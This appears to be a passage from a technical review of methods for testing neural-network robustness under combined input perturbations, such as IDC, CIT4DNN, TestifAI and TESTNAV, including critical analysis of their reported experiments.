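A high coverage score can also come from inputs that are unusual for the network but don't expose faults. Testers can check for this by adding adversarial examples to a test set, then adding ordinary noisy samples instead, and comparing the gains in coverage. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design for language models. If noise raises the score as much as adversarial examples do, the score reflects how unusual the inputs are more than whether they expose faults.

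### Coverage of learned features

Strange inputs are a problem for image tests too. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) found that three programs for testing networks produced large numbers of invalid images. Input distribution coverage (IDC) is designed to exclude such images from the score. It takes its factors from the training data and does not use the network under test.

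IDC uses a *variational autoencoder*, a variant of the autoencoder in the rotated-digit experiment. It learns to spread each of the numbers that describe an image in an approximately normal distribution over the training images, the familiar bell curve. Each number is a *latent dimension*. The method has five steps:

1. A filter removes images that are too unlike the training data.
2. The autoencoder converts each remaining image into its latent numbers, and IDC drops the dimensions that barely vary between images.
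3. IDC also removes images whose latent numbers are jointly too improbable.
4. It divides each dimension into intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, the boundaries of a standard bell curve are −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
5. It calculates the t-way coverage of these intervals.

Because the shape of the distribution is known, IDC can calculate the number of possible combinations, which DeepCT cannot do.

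Dola and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites, a set of synthetic images of white shapes on a black background. They began with four test images, and the filter removed one that was entirely black. The autoencoder used five dimensions with four intervals each, which gave 20 intervals to cover when t = 1. The three remaining images covered 11 of them, or 55%. To cover the other nine, the team chose two new lists of latent numbers and used the autoencoder to turn them into images.

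In a larger experiment on dSprites, the team compared two ways to enlarge a test set. One added images with new features, such as a new shape or size, and the other added about nine times as many images without new features. The images with new features increased coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. IDC therefore responds to variety, at least on simple images whose features are known.

The evidence that it finds faults is weaker. The team reports a correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images in a test set. But each test set in a sequence contained all the images from the one before, so neither coverage nor the number of misclassified images could fall. The correlation would probably have been close to 1 even if the team had added images at random. Comparing different test sets of the same size would be more informative.

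### CIT4DNN: covering arrays that produce images

IDC measures existing images, while *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same latent dimensions to make new ones. It builds a covering array in which each column is a latent dimension and each entry is an interval. For each row, it picks a point inside the intervals, and the autoencoder turns that point into an image.

For MNIST, the autoencoder had nine useful dimensions. Dividing each into 20 intervals gives 512 billion combinations, but about 14,700 images covered every triple. Covering every triple requires at least 20³ = 8,000 images. The program can make a new array by rearranging the columns of an existing one, and it can reuse an array for any dataset with the same number of dimensions.

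The program can also restrict the images to rare ones. Points near the edge of the latent distribution correspond to images that are improbable under the autoencoder. A solver moves each point into the required region. The team compared a common region containing 99% of the distribution with a rare region containing about 0.01%.

The experiments covered handwritten digits, clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), runway images from an aircraft (TaxiNet) and simulated driving (Udacity). The team trained two networks on each dataset and counted a fault whenever the two networks disagreed. For the runway and driving images, the networks disagreed if their steering or heading angles had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range.

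| Dataset | Latent dimensions | Common images | Faults (%) | Rare images | Faults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 | 14,658 | 5.2 | 16,073 | 19.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12 | 17,777 | 24.4 | 18,366 | 27.0 |
| SVHN | 30 | 29,702 | 18.6 | 29,717 | 24.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 13,504 | 12.9 | 15,446 | 17.0 |
| Udacity | 23 | 26,028 | 6.0 | 26,071 | 6.0 |

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) argues that CIT4DNN may miss faults because it targets rare inputs instead of a network's weaknesses. Rare images did produce more disagreements on four of the datasets, but not on simulated driving, the dataset closest to the pedestrian example.

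A disagreement is also an imperfect sign of a fault. Counting disagreements misses cases in which both networks make the same mistake, and includes images so unclear that neither answer is wrong. The two MNIST networks had error rates of 0.95% and 1.47% on real test images, so they could disagree on at most 2.4% of them. They disagreed on 5.2% of the generated images from the common region, perhaps because the generated digits are more varied or less clear than the real ones.

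The team compared CIT4DNN with three other ways of generating tests:

- **Random sampling** of latent points needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many images to cover every triple in the common region. In the rare region, it ran for an hour on each dataset and covered 85% to 97% of triples, while CIT4DNN covered all of them in about eight minutes or less.
- **SINVAD**, which searches the latent space for failures, found 842 faults in common MNIST images in five hours, compared with 671 for a single CIT4DNN array. A second array raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339, after 50 seconds in all. CIT4DNN found more faults on the other two datasets in this comparison.
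- **DeepHyperion-CS**, which uses features chosen by people, ran for an hour on MNIST. CIT4DNN took less than two minutes, and its common and rare images together included more combinations of brightness, slant and pen movement.

The comparison with random sampling measured coverage and time but not faults. It shows that covering arrays cover triples efficiently, as they are designed to. It is still unknown whether they expose more faults than the same number of random images from the same autoencoder.

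### Latent dimensions and weather

A latent combination cannot be read as a combination of named conditions, such as darkness and rain, because one dimension may mix several features and one feature may be spread over several dimensions, as Dola and colleagues acknowledge. The factors also depend on the autoencoder. Four autoencoders trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had 11, 11, 25 and 63 useful dimensions. A tester who finds that interval 3 of dimension 7 never occurs with interval 18 of dimension 12 has no obvious way to tell a driver which additional images to collect.

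Dola's group replies that the dimensions do not need names to measure variety, because the intervals will divide a feature in some way wherever the autoencoder stores it. A tester can also look at the images for a missing combination, and the result against DeepHyperion-CS suggests that covering unnamed dimensions can also cover recognisable features. These points defend IDC well as a general measure of variety, but they do not help a team that must show it has tested rain at night.

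Perturbation tests deliberately make images unlike the training data, so IDC's filter may reject many of them. In one IDC experiment, the filter rejected the vast majority of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images whose brightness had been changed, so the team left brightness out of those results. If the pedestrian detector's training data contain no wet nights, the filter might discard the images that most need testing. IDC can show how much of the training data's variety a test set contains, but it is poorly suited to finding conditions that the training data lack.

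CIT4DNN has the same limit, since its images come from an autoencoder trained on that data. Even reproducing the data can be hard. By one measure of realism, only 27% of the real Udacity driving images had a generated image close to them, compared with 75% for MNIST.

The pedestrian team could still use learned features, through IDC, to choose a varied set of original photographs, since differences in people's clothing, posture, size and position are tedious to label. The team could then use a covering array of named perturbations to determine how much darkness, rain and blur to add to each photograph.

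## Predicting untested combinations from single and paired tests

TestifAI, the testing program from Arif and colleagues, uses a network's scores on simpler tests to estimate how well it performs under a combination that nobody has run. Coverage scores don't provide this estimate. If the pedestrian team has tested darkness with rain, darkness with blur and rain with blur, TestifAI can use those results to estimate the score for all three together. Arif and colleagues call the method *partial model tomography*, after the medical scans that reconstruct the inside of a body from X-ray images at many angles.

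The user chooses the perturbation families and severity levels. TestifAI runs every configuration with one or two perturbations, then trains a statistical model on the results to predict the scores of all configurations with three or more. The user can then ask for the average score over any region of the test space, such as "high darkness and at least medium rain". In the pedestrian example, this region has 128 configurations. TestifAI would measure the two that contain only darkness and rain, and predict the other 126. The average gives all 128 equal weight, although a scene with all five families at their highest level is probably much rarer than most of the others.

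### How many tests the program runs

Suppose each of k families has m levels above "none". Each family can appear alone at any of its levels, which gives km configurations of order one. There are C(k, 2) ways to choose two families and m² ways to set their levels, which gives C(k, 2) · m² configurations of order two.

The main experiments used three families of perturbations with five levels each, which gives 15 configurations with one perturbation and 75 with two. Together with the clean test, these make up 91 of the 216 possible configurations. TestifAI predicts the scores of the remaining 125, which combine all three families.

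For the pedestrian example, the program would run 1 + 15 + 90 = 106 of the 1,024 configurations. With ten families at the same levels, it would run 436 out of more than a million. The number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of families, because the number of pairs does.

The 16-test covering array is much shorter, but it includes high darkness with medium rain only in a test that also contains low blur and medium noise. TestifAI tests high darkness and medium rain with no other perturbations, so the team can compare the result with the scores for darkness alone and rain alone. TestifAI's 106 tests are also exactly enough to estimate every single and paired effect.

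The disadvantage is that none of TestifAI's 106 tests combines three families, so they could not expose a failure that requires darkness, rain and blur together. The 64-test array for triples could expose such a failure.

### The product rule

If perturbations act independently, a tester can predict the score for a combination by multiplying the scores for its individual perturbations, as in the earlier example from Arif and colleagues (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). The 15 single-perturbation tests would then be enough to predict the score for every combination.

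This simple product is correct only for a network that makes no mistakes on clean inputs. Otherwise, it counts the same mistakes several times. One of the networks in the experiments, a driving detector, is right on 82.2% of clean images. Three harmless perturbations would each leave its score at 0.822, but the product of the three scores is 0.555. To correct this, the tester can multiply the shares of clean performance that survive each perturbation. If c is the clean score and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the single-perturbation scores, the prediction is

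c · (r₁/c) · (r₂/c) · (r₃/c) = r₁r₂r₃ / c²

For two families, the product has to be divided by c once. With this correction, the three harmless perturbations give 0.822, as they should.

Sometimes only some of the families are independent. Suppose the pedestrian detector scores 0.5 in rain with blur, below the 0.56 that the product rule predicts, but darkness acts independently of both. The tester can then predict the score for all three together by multiplying the score for darkness by the measured score for the pair, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

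### Testing for independence

To find out whether the product rule holds, Arif and colleagues propose comparing its predictions with the measured second-order scores in a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / [r(1 − r) / N]

Here r̂ is the measured score of a configuration, r is the score the product rule predicts, and N is the number of inputs. The denominator is the squared standard error, so each term measures the gap relative to sampling error. If the rule holds, each term is about 1 on average, so the sum over 75 configurations should be near 75 and would exceed 96 only about one time in 20.

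With many inputs, the test can reject independence because of gaps too small to matter. Suppose the rule predicts 0.72 for darkness with rain and the team measures 0.70 on 10,000 images. The standard error is 0.45 percentage points, so this gap of 2 points adds about 20 to the sum. Two such gaps among 75 otherwise independent configurations would usually push the sum above 96. The tester should therefore also look at the size of the gaps.

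The limit of 96 is also approximate. The formula treats the predicted scores as exact, but they come from measurements that have errors, which can make the sum too large. Using the same images in every test can make the sum too small, because a sample with unusually easy images raises the measured and predicted scores together.

Even if every pair passes the test, the three families may not be independent as a group. Arif and colleagues argue that they probably are "under realistic scenarios", but pairwise independence doesn't guarantee this mathematically. For example, a detector might be able to recognise a person by colour, outline or fine texture. Darkness removes the colour, rain breaks up the outline and blur removes the texture. Any one or two of these perturbations leave at least one usable cue, so the detector scores 1.0 on every single and paired test. All three together leave none,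 so it scores 0. The product rule predicts 1.0 for this combination, and so would any other method that extrapolates from the single and paired scores alone.

### How the random forest predicts a score

Because perturbations are often not independent, TestifAI predicts results with a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes/no questions, such as "is blur above level 2?", to split its training data into small groups of similar cases. For a new combination, the tree finds the matching group and predicts the share of correct answers the network gave in that group. The forest averages the predictions of its trees.

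Each training example consists of a configuration and a 1 or 0 for whether the network was right on one image. The random forest never receives the image, so it can predict what share of images the network will get right but not which ones. Arif and colleagues chose random forests because they were about as accurate as gradient-boosted trees, simple neural networks and Bayesian networks but needed less data.

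Each of the forest's 100 trees was trained on all the training data and could use any family at each question. The trees should therefore differ little, except when two questions are equally good, so the forest should behave much like a single tree.

The training data also limit what a tree can learn about three families together. Suppose a tree must predict the score for darkness, rain and blur, all high. It might split first on whether darkness is high and then on whether rain is high. Blur is absent from all the remaining training examples, because no training test contained more than two families. The tree therefore cannot split on blur, and it returns the measured score for darkness and rain. If the trees grow to full depth, which is the default in the software library that Arif and colleagues used, each tree predicts the score of a three-family configuration by copying the score of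 one of its pairs.

This works well when two perturbations cause most of the drop in score. When the perturbation left out of the pair also lowers the score, the prediction is too high. In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three pairs score 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 if the perturbations are independent. The forest would predict at least 0.56 for all three together, but the correct score is 0.504.

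A simple formula could use all three pairs instead of one. If r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the paired scores, a tester could predict

c · r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃ / (r₁r₂r₃)

This formula gives the same answer as the corrected product rule when the perturbations are independent, and adjusts that answer when some pairs do better or worse than expected. It needs no tests beyond those TestifAI already runs. Arif and colleagues did not compare their forest with this formula or with the product rule, so it's unclear how much the forest adds to a calculation a tester could do by hand.

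### Accuracy on five benchmarks

The experiments covered four image tasks and one language task. The last column lists the perturbation families. The main experiments used the first three in each row, and a further experiment used all four.

| Task | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 98.4 | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7 | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
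| Objects in driving scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2 | shift, scale, contrast, brightness |
| German traffic signs | CNN-SE | 97.6 | darkening, video coding errors, blur, overexposure |
| Pairs of questions with the same or different meanings | RoBERTa | 91.2 | synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation |

To check the predictions, Arif and colleagues also ran every configuration that TestifAI would normally skip. With three families, all predictions for the small photographs and the question pairs were within 0.05 of the true score. Across the benchmarks, more than 90% of predictions were within 0.1.

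These figures include the 91 configurations the forest was trained on, where its errors were close to zero. If all the larger errors were among the other 125 configurations, up to 17% of the predictions for those could have been off by more than 0.1.

Arif and colleagues define the error as the predicted score minus the true score, so a positive error means the forest overestimated the network's robustness. They call positive errors underestimates, but this is probably a wording mistake, since they repeat the formula for their other results.

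They also measured the error in the average score over larger regions. Dividing each family's levels into 0 to 2 and 3 to 5 produced eight regions of 27 configurations each. In the most severe region, all three families are at level 3 or higher, so none of its configurations were in the forest's training data. The largest error there on any benchmark was 0.109. If this error is positive, as printed, the forest overestimated one network's robustness in that region by about 11 percentage points. Copying the scores of pairs would produce an overestimate.

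The paper's main claim is an aggregate error below 7%. This must be an average or refer to broader regions, since the error in the most severe region was larger. The average over all 216 configurations includes the 42% of scores that TestifAI has already measured, and overestimates can cancel underestimates.

Predictions were less accurate for digits and traffic signs than for the other tasks, even though both had at least ten times as many test inputs as the driving scenes. Arif and colleagues think the combined effects of severe perturbations were harder to predict on these two benchmarks.

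The forest's settings may also have improved its results, because Arif and colleagues chose them by comparing the forest's predictions with a held-out set of actual third-order scores. A team that runs only single and paired tests would not have these scores and would have to assume that the same settings suit its own network.

### Comparison with randomly chosen tests

A team could also train the forest on configurations chosen at random from the whole test space, including some that combine three or four perturbations. Arif and colleagues compared this with adding single perturbations first, then pairs, and so on. They varied the size of the training set from 10% to 100% of all configurations and repeated each experiment ten times.

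Starting with the lowest orders consistently gave a smaller mean squared error than choosing the same number of tests at random. The comparison was not quite equal, though, because the error was measured on the leftover configurations, which were all complicated after training on the lowest orders but mixed after random selection. Training on a covering array, which was not tried, would have shown whether it is better to leave the other families off or to vary them.

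In the experiment with four families, single and paired tests made up only 171 of the 1,296 configurations, or 13%. The forest predicted the remaining 500 configurations of order three and 625 of order four. Its mean squared error was similar to that with three families, but Arif and colleagues do not give errors for individual predictions or separate regions in this experiment. The pedestrian example has 243 configurations of order five, and there is no evidence yet on how well the method predicts them.

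### Stopping a test early

TestifAI can also save time within each test by running the network on only some of the inputs. It scores the inputs in batches of 100 and stops when three successive differences between batch scores are all smaller than 0.005. A batch of 100 can only have a score in steps of 0.01, so the test stops early only if four batches in a row have the same number of correct answers.

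Four batches agree fairly often when the network is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With a true score of 0.99, any four batches have about a 1 in 26 chance of agreeing. With a true score of 0.8, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, so a test with 10,000 images would usually run to the end. This is a sensible way to save effort because scores near 0.5 need more images for the same precision than scores near 0 or 1.

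The table shows how many times the network had to process an input in the experiments with three families. The numbers come from the published version of the paper by Arif and colleagues.

| Task | All 216 configurations | Single and paired tests | With early stopping | Total saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.2 million | 900,000 | 600,000 | 73 |
| Small photographs | 2.2 million | 900,000 | 845,000 | 62 |
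| Driving scenes | 216,000 | 90,000 | 58,000 | 73 |
| Traffic signs | 2.7 million | 1.1 million | 458,000 | 83 |
| Question pairs | 108,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 58 |

Arif and colleagues summarise the savings as 60% to 80%. Most of this comes from skipping the 125 third-order configurations, which saves 58% on every task. Early stopping added a large saving for traffic signs but none for question pairs.

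With more families, TestifAI skips a larger share of the configurations. In the pedestrian example, testing 106 configurations on 10,000 images each would take 1.06 million runs of the network instead of about 10 million, which is about 90% fewer even without early stopping. But the team would rely on predictions for 90% of its scores.

Counting runs of the network can also understate how long a test takes, because applying the perturbations takes time too. This took 77 times as long as running the network for the tiny digit network, but only 9% as long for the small photographs. The number of runs is a better guide to total time for larger networks, because they take longer to run while the perturbations take the same time to apply.

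### Evidence from robot-control networks

The five networks in these experiments are small, and LeNet-5 dates from the 1990s. Some evidence about larger networks comes from robot control. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests a combination of three changes to a robot's task, and also tests two of them together. From the single-change results, the corrected product rule would predict success rates of 50% to 73% for that pair, depending on the network, but the five robot-control networks succeeded in 11% to 13% of attempts. Adding the third change moved each network's success rate by less than two percentage points.

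A prediction from the single tests would therefore have been badly wrong for the triple, while one from the paired test would have been good. TestifAI should work best when results follow this pattern. However, this is only one triple, and if the pair had already made most of the tasks impossible, a third change could hardly have made the results worse.

Whether perturbations interact also depends on the network. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) tested two robot-control networks, OpenVLA and π0.5, under six visual perturbations, including dim light, blur and fog. The study ran each perturbation alone and every pair, then trained a model to estimate how much the risk of failure would fall if a perturbation were absent. For several pairs, removing both perturbations reduced OpenVLA's estimated risk by far more than the sum of the reductions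 from removing each one. This happens when either perturbation alone is enough to make the robot fail. For π0.5, the reductions were mostly additive. These are the model's estimates, not direct measurements, but they suggest that a team should not assume perturbations that are independent for one network are also independent for another.

Sobolewski and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting whether OpenVLA would fail in a particular attempt. One used only the average failure rate for the combination of perturbations present. The other was their model, which receives the camera image and the robot's instructions. Given one failed and one successful attempt, the average failure rates assigned the higher risk to the failed one about 86% of the time, compared with 92% to 93% for the model. Part of the difference may be due to the strength of the perturbations, which the averages left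 out and TestifAI would include. But the scene can also matter, and TestifAI's forest receives no information about it.

### Failures that appear only at higher orders

An average can look accurate even when the forest misses a serious failure. Suppose the forest correctly predicts a score of 0.9 for 26 of the 27 configurations in a region, but the last one's true score is 0. The error in the region's average is 3.3 percentage points, well within the errors that Arif and colleagues report. The same problem exists within a single configuration. Sawada and Kasahara found that an average can stay steady despite many individual changes.

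Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI may give wrong estimates when an effect appears only with three or more perturbations. They recommend that teams who suspect such effects spend a small part of the budget on third-order tests. In their experiment with four families, adding some of these tests to the training data improved the predictions. One likely reason is that the trees could then learn what a third perturbation does when two others are present.

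The team can also check the forest's predictions against some third-order tests before adding those tests to the training data. If the errors are large, the team should not rely on the remaining predictions. The program cannot yet identify which third-order configurations are worth testing, so the team has to use its own judgement or choose at random.

In the pedestrian example, the team could run 27 of the 270 third-order configurations, increasing the total from 106 tests to 133. If the detector failed whenever darkness, rain and blur were all present, at any level, a random choice of 27 would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it failed only when all three were high, the chance would be 10%.

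## Searching for severe failures on recognisable inputs

A few random tests would probably miss a detector failure that occurs only when darkness, rain and blur are all high. To improve the odds of finding it, a search program uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones.

The argument for searching is that some combinations are much more informative than others. Slight darkening may do no harm, while an image with all five perturbations at their highest level may be so degraded that nobody would expect the detector to work. The most informative failures occur when a person can still easily see what the image shows. On this view, a team with a limited budget should look for those failures instead of spreading its tests evenly. Arif and colleagues built TESTNAV to do this.

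### Loss of performance and similarity

TESTNAV gives each configuration θ two scores. The first is the loss of performance:

δ(θ) = max(ψ(D) − ψ(T_θ), 0)

Here D is the clean test set, T_θ is the same set after the perturbations, and ψ is the network's performance, such as its robustness score. If the detector's score falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the loss is 0.35.

The second score, ρ(θ), measures how similar the perturbed inputs are to the originals. For images, TESTNAV can use SSIM, which compares each image with its original, or KID, which compares the whole perturbed set with the whole clean set. For text and code, it can use chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, or BERT-F1, which compares a language model's representations of the inputs. A high similarity score does not prove that the original correct answer is still correct for the perturbed input.

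One configuration *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The configurations that no other configuration dominates make up the *Pareto front*. Suppose the pedestrian team has tested four configurations:

| Configuration | Loss | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A: low darkness, low rain | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| B: high fog | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C: medium darkness, low rain, low blur | 0.40 | 0.75 |
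| D: all five families high | 0.95 | 0.10 |

C dominates B, because it does more harm and its images look more like the originals. Nothing dominates A, C or D, so these three form the front. D is on the front even though its images are barely recognisable, because no other configuration does as much harm. The front is a list of trade-offs, and the tester still has to decide which of them matter.

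A simpler method combines the two scores into one, for example by taking the smaller. This ranks C first with 0.40, followed by B (0.20), A (0.15) and D (0.10). It finds the best compromise, but places B ahead of A and D, which are both on the front.

### The search loop

TESTNAV uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates. The search works as follows:

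1. TESTNAV picks 110 configurations at random and runs the network on each. These form the first population.
2. It selects parents from the population and combines them (*crossover*). With the levels listed as darkness, rain, blur, fog and noise, the parents (3, 1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0, 1) might produce (3, 2, 0, 1, 0).
3. It changes some levels at random (*mutation*), for example by raising blur from 0 to 1.
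4. It runs the network on the new configurations and reuses the stored scores of any it has seen before.
5. It ranks parents and offspring together. Configurations that no other dominates get rank 1. TESTNAV sets these aside, gives rank 2 to those that none of the rest dominates, and so on.
6. It keeps the 110 best-ranked configurations. If only part of a rank fits, it prefers configurations whose scores differ most from their neighbours', which keeps the population spread along the front.

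Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. The starting population is large for a small problem. In the pedestrian example, the first step alone would take more tests than the 106 that TestifAI needs in total.

### How quickly TESTNAV finds the front

To establish the true fronts, Arif and colleagues ran all 1,296 configurations of four families at six levels on each of four benchmarks:

- **Tiny-ImageNet**: an image classifier and 10,000 small photographs, with speckle noise, glass blur, brightness changes and pixelation.
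- **QQP**: the question-pair task from the TestifAI experiments, with the same four perturbation families.
- **HumanEval** and **MBPP**: a model that writes short programs, with typos and changes to letter case, spaces and line breaks in its instructions.

Using two similarity measures for each benchmark gave eight fronts, each with 12 to 30 configurations. Arif and colleagues then ran every search method ten times with different random seeds.

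Changing the seed changes the search but not the measured scores, which the study treats as exact. Treating them as exact is doubtful for HumanEval, where the model solved only about 38 of the 164 clean problems (23.2%). One problem more or less could move a configuration on or off the "true" front.

In the best case, TESTNAV found the whole front 2.15 times sooner than a baseline that also found all of it. But to find the whole front, TESTNAV had to run between 35.8% and 89.3% of the configurations, or about 464 to 1,157. Running configurations in random order would require 92% to 97% of them on average, because the last member of the front is usually found near the end.

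The next table gives the share of the front that each method had found, averaged over the whole run. Random search scores about 0.5. Greedy search repeatedly moves to the best configuration one level away and restarts elsewhere when it can't improve. Greedy search and the single-score genetic search both use the smaller of the two scores.

| Benchmark and measure | TESTNAV | Greedy | Single-score genetic | Random |
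|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSIM | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| QQP, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| QQP, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP, chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
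| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV was best on three of the eight fronts, greedy search on three and single-score genetic search on two. Arif and colleagues conclude that searching for a Pareto front helps when the front is broad. However, greedy search did best on the largest front, MBPP with BERT-F1, which has 30 configurations.

The comparison also favours TESTNAV because Arif and colleagues chose its population size and other settings by trying 64 versions on these same fronts, then gave the single-score genetic search the settings that suited TESTNAV. A team testing a new network would not know the true front, so it could not tune TESTNAV this way.

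Searching for loss alone scored 0.185 to 0.384, worse than random, probably because it leads to ruined inputs. Searching for similarity alone scored 0.612 to 0.771. Since TESTNAV never scored above 0.730, similarity alone must have beaten it on at least one front. Searching for similarity could save a lot of computation, because measuring it does not require running the network under test. A team could rank all its configurations by similarity, then run the network on the most recognisable ones.

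### Combinations of three and four families

Testing no further than pairs would miss many of the configurations on the fronts. The table below counts the configurations on each front by order. The last column is calculated from these counts, as explained after the table.

| Benchmark and measure | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Share in orders 1 and 2 (%) | Average share found, lowest orders first |
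|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSIM | 9 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 78 | 0.860 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | 4 | 7 | 14 | 2 | 41 | 0.755 |
| QQP, chrF | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 69 | 0.792 |
| QQP, BERT-F1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75 | 0.802 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 25 | 0.679 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 71 | 0.864 |
| MBPP, chrF | 1 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 25 | 0.650 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 63 | 0.762 |

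On Tiny-ImageNet, testing every perturbation alone and in pairs would find 21 of the 27 configurations on the SSIM front, but only 11 of the 27 on the KID front. The network and its losses are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the similarity measure. A team therefore cannot tell how much it misses by stopping at pairs until it has chosen a similarity measure.

Testing in a fixed order seems to work well, judging by the counts reported by Arif and colleagues, although they argue that it is ineffective because similarity does not fall steadily as the number of perturbations rises. Suppose a tester runs the clean input first, then all configurations of order one, two, three and four in turn, in random order within each group. The last column gives the average share of the front that this tester would have found over the run. This share is higher than the score of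 every method in the study on six of the eight fronts.

Single perturbations and pairs are a small share of the configurations but contain a large part of most fronts, which favours testing the lowest orders first. TESTNAV did better on the two code benchmarks under chrF, where three-quarters of the front has order three or four. It may also be faster for a tester who needs the complete front, since testing the lowest orders first leaves any fourth-order members until the end.

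A team could combine Arif and colleagues' two programs by measuring the similarity of every higher-order configuration directly, predicting the losses with TestifAI, and running the network only on configurations that appear to be near the front. Arif and colleagues have not reported trying this.

### Neuron activations and uncertainty as guides

Some programs search for inputs that activate new neurons or leave the network unsure of its answer. Arif and colleagues tested whether such signals lead to the same configurations by using each of seven as the only guide for a search on Tiny-ImageNet. Four were forms of neuron coverage, one measured the network's uncertainty, and two measured how unusual an input was compared with the training data.

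The most successful signal was a form of neuron coverage that divides each neuron's output range into many intervals. Guided by it, the search found 90.0% of the front under SSIM, compared with 99.3% for TESTNAV. Under KID, both found 99.3%. With the weakest signal, another form of neuron coverage, the search found 49.6% of the SSIM front. With the uncertainty score, it found between 58% and 90%.

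These are the final figures, after each search had proposed 6,480 configurations, five times the 1,296 that exist. Random search never repeats a configuration, so it finds the whole front within 1,296 proposals. If a search ends with half the front, most of its proposals must have been repeats.

### Covering arrays followed by search

Testers can also use a covering array to decide where a search should start. An early example is Sim-ATAV, a program for testing self-driving systems in a simulator. It treats the model of a parked car and the presence of fog as discrete factors, and speeds and positions as continuous ones. A covering array first combines the discrete factors with a few values of the continuous ones. The program then takes the scenes that came closest to the target behaviour, keeps their discrete factors fixed, and tunes the continuous ones by simulated annealing.

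The first paper on the program, *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), used a scene with 16 factors and about 31 billion combinations. An array of 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of values. The aim was to find near-misses and very gentle collisions, which show where safe behaviour ends. Over 20 trials of 200 simulations each, running the array and then simulated annealing came closest to this boundary on average. Running the array and then randomly changing the continuous factors came second, and purely random testing came last.

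The ranking shows that annealing helped, but it is less clear that covering pairs did. Both methods that used an array concentrated their last 153 simulations on the most promising scenes, while random testing had no such stage. A fairer comparison would have run 47 random tests and then refined the best of them.

A year later, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, applied the method to a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. Their covering array included every triple of the four factors they considered most critical and every pair of the others, which took 195 tests. The car hit something in 67 of them. A search that started from seven of the passing scenes found five more collisions in up to 300 further simulations. For two other requirements, which concerned failures of the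 car's sensors, the array found 65 and 67 failures, and the search added 8 and 12. Most of the known failures came from the array, although the search had the harder task of making passing scenes fail.

A simulated failure may not occur in reality. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, checked this for a small wheeled robot. Their search has objectives much like TESTNAV's, which are to change the robot's steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. In a sample they repeated on the physical robot, 95% of the perturbations that caused failures in simulation also did so in reality, but the simulation had predicted only 67% of the real failures.

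### What a search leaves out

A search that finds many failures may still miss most of the conditions that cause them. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) explains why. If we plot every possible test by its two scores, the failures usually fill an area, but the Pareto front is only a line along its edge. In TESTNAV's experiments, the fronts contained 1% to 2% of the configurations.

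Sorokin and colleagues tested this argument on an automated parking system and a digit classifier. For the parking system, they ran 15,625 evenly spaced simulations to map where failures occurred, then measured how far each known failure was from the nearest one that a search had found. NSGA-II covered the failures no better than random testing on either system, even though they counted every failure it found during the search, not only those on the final front. Rewarding NSGA-II for novel tests closed about half the gap on average, but it still did not outperform random testing.

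This objection is not serious if a team wants only the worst recognisable cases, but it matters more if the team wants to know every kind of failure. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023), which NIST cites, illustrates this with emergency-braking systems. Each method had about 1,000 simulations per run. On the first system, a genetic search caused an average of 198 crashes per run, compared with 39 for random testing and 36 for a pairwise array.

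On the second system, the search caused even more crashes, but its ten runs, with about 9,400 simulations in total, never produced a frontal collision with the second of two pedestrians. Random testing also produced none in 9,780 simulations. The pairwise array produced one in 978 simulations, and a three-way array produced 286 in 21,418. If the random scenes had resembled those in the three-way array, random testing should have produced about 130 of these collisions, so the three-way array probably did better partly because it generated a different mix of scenes.

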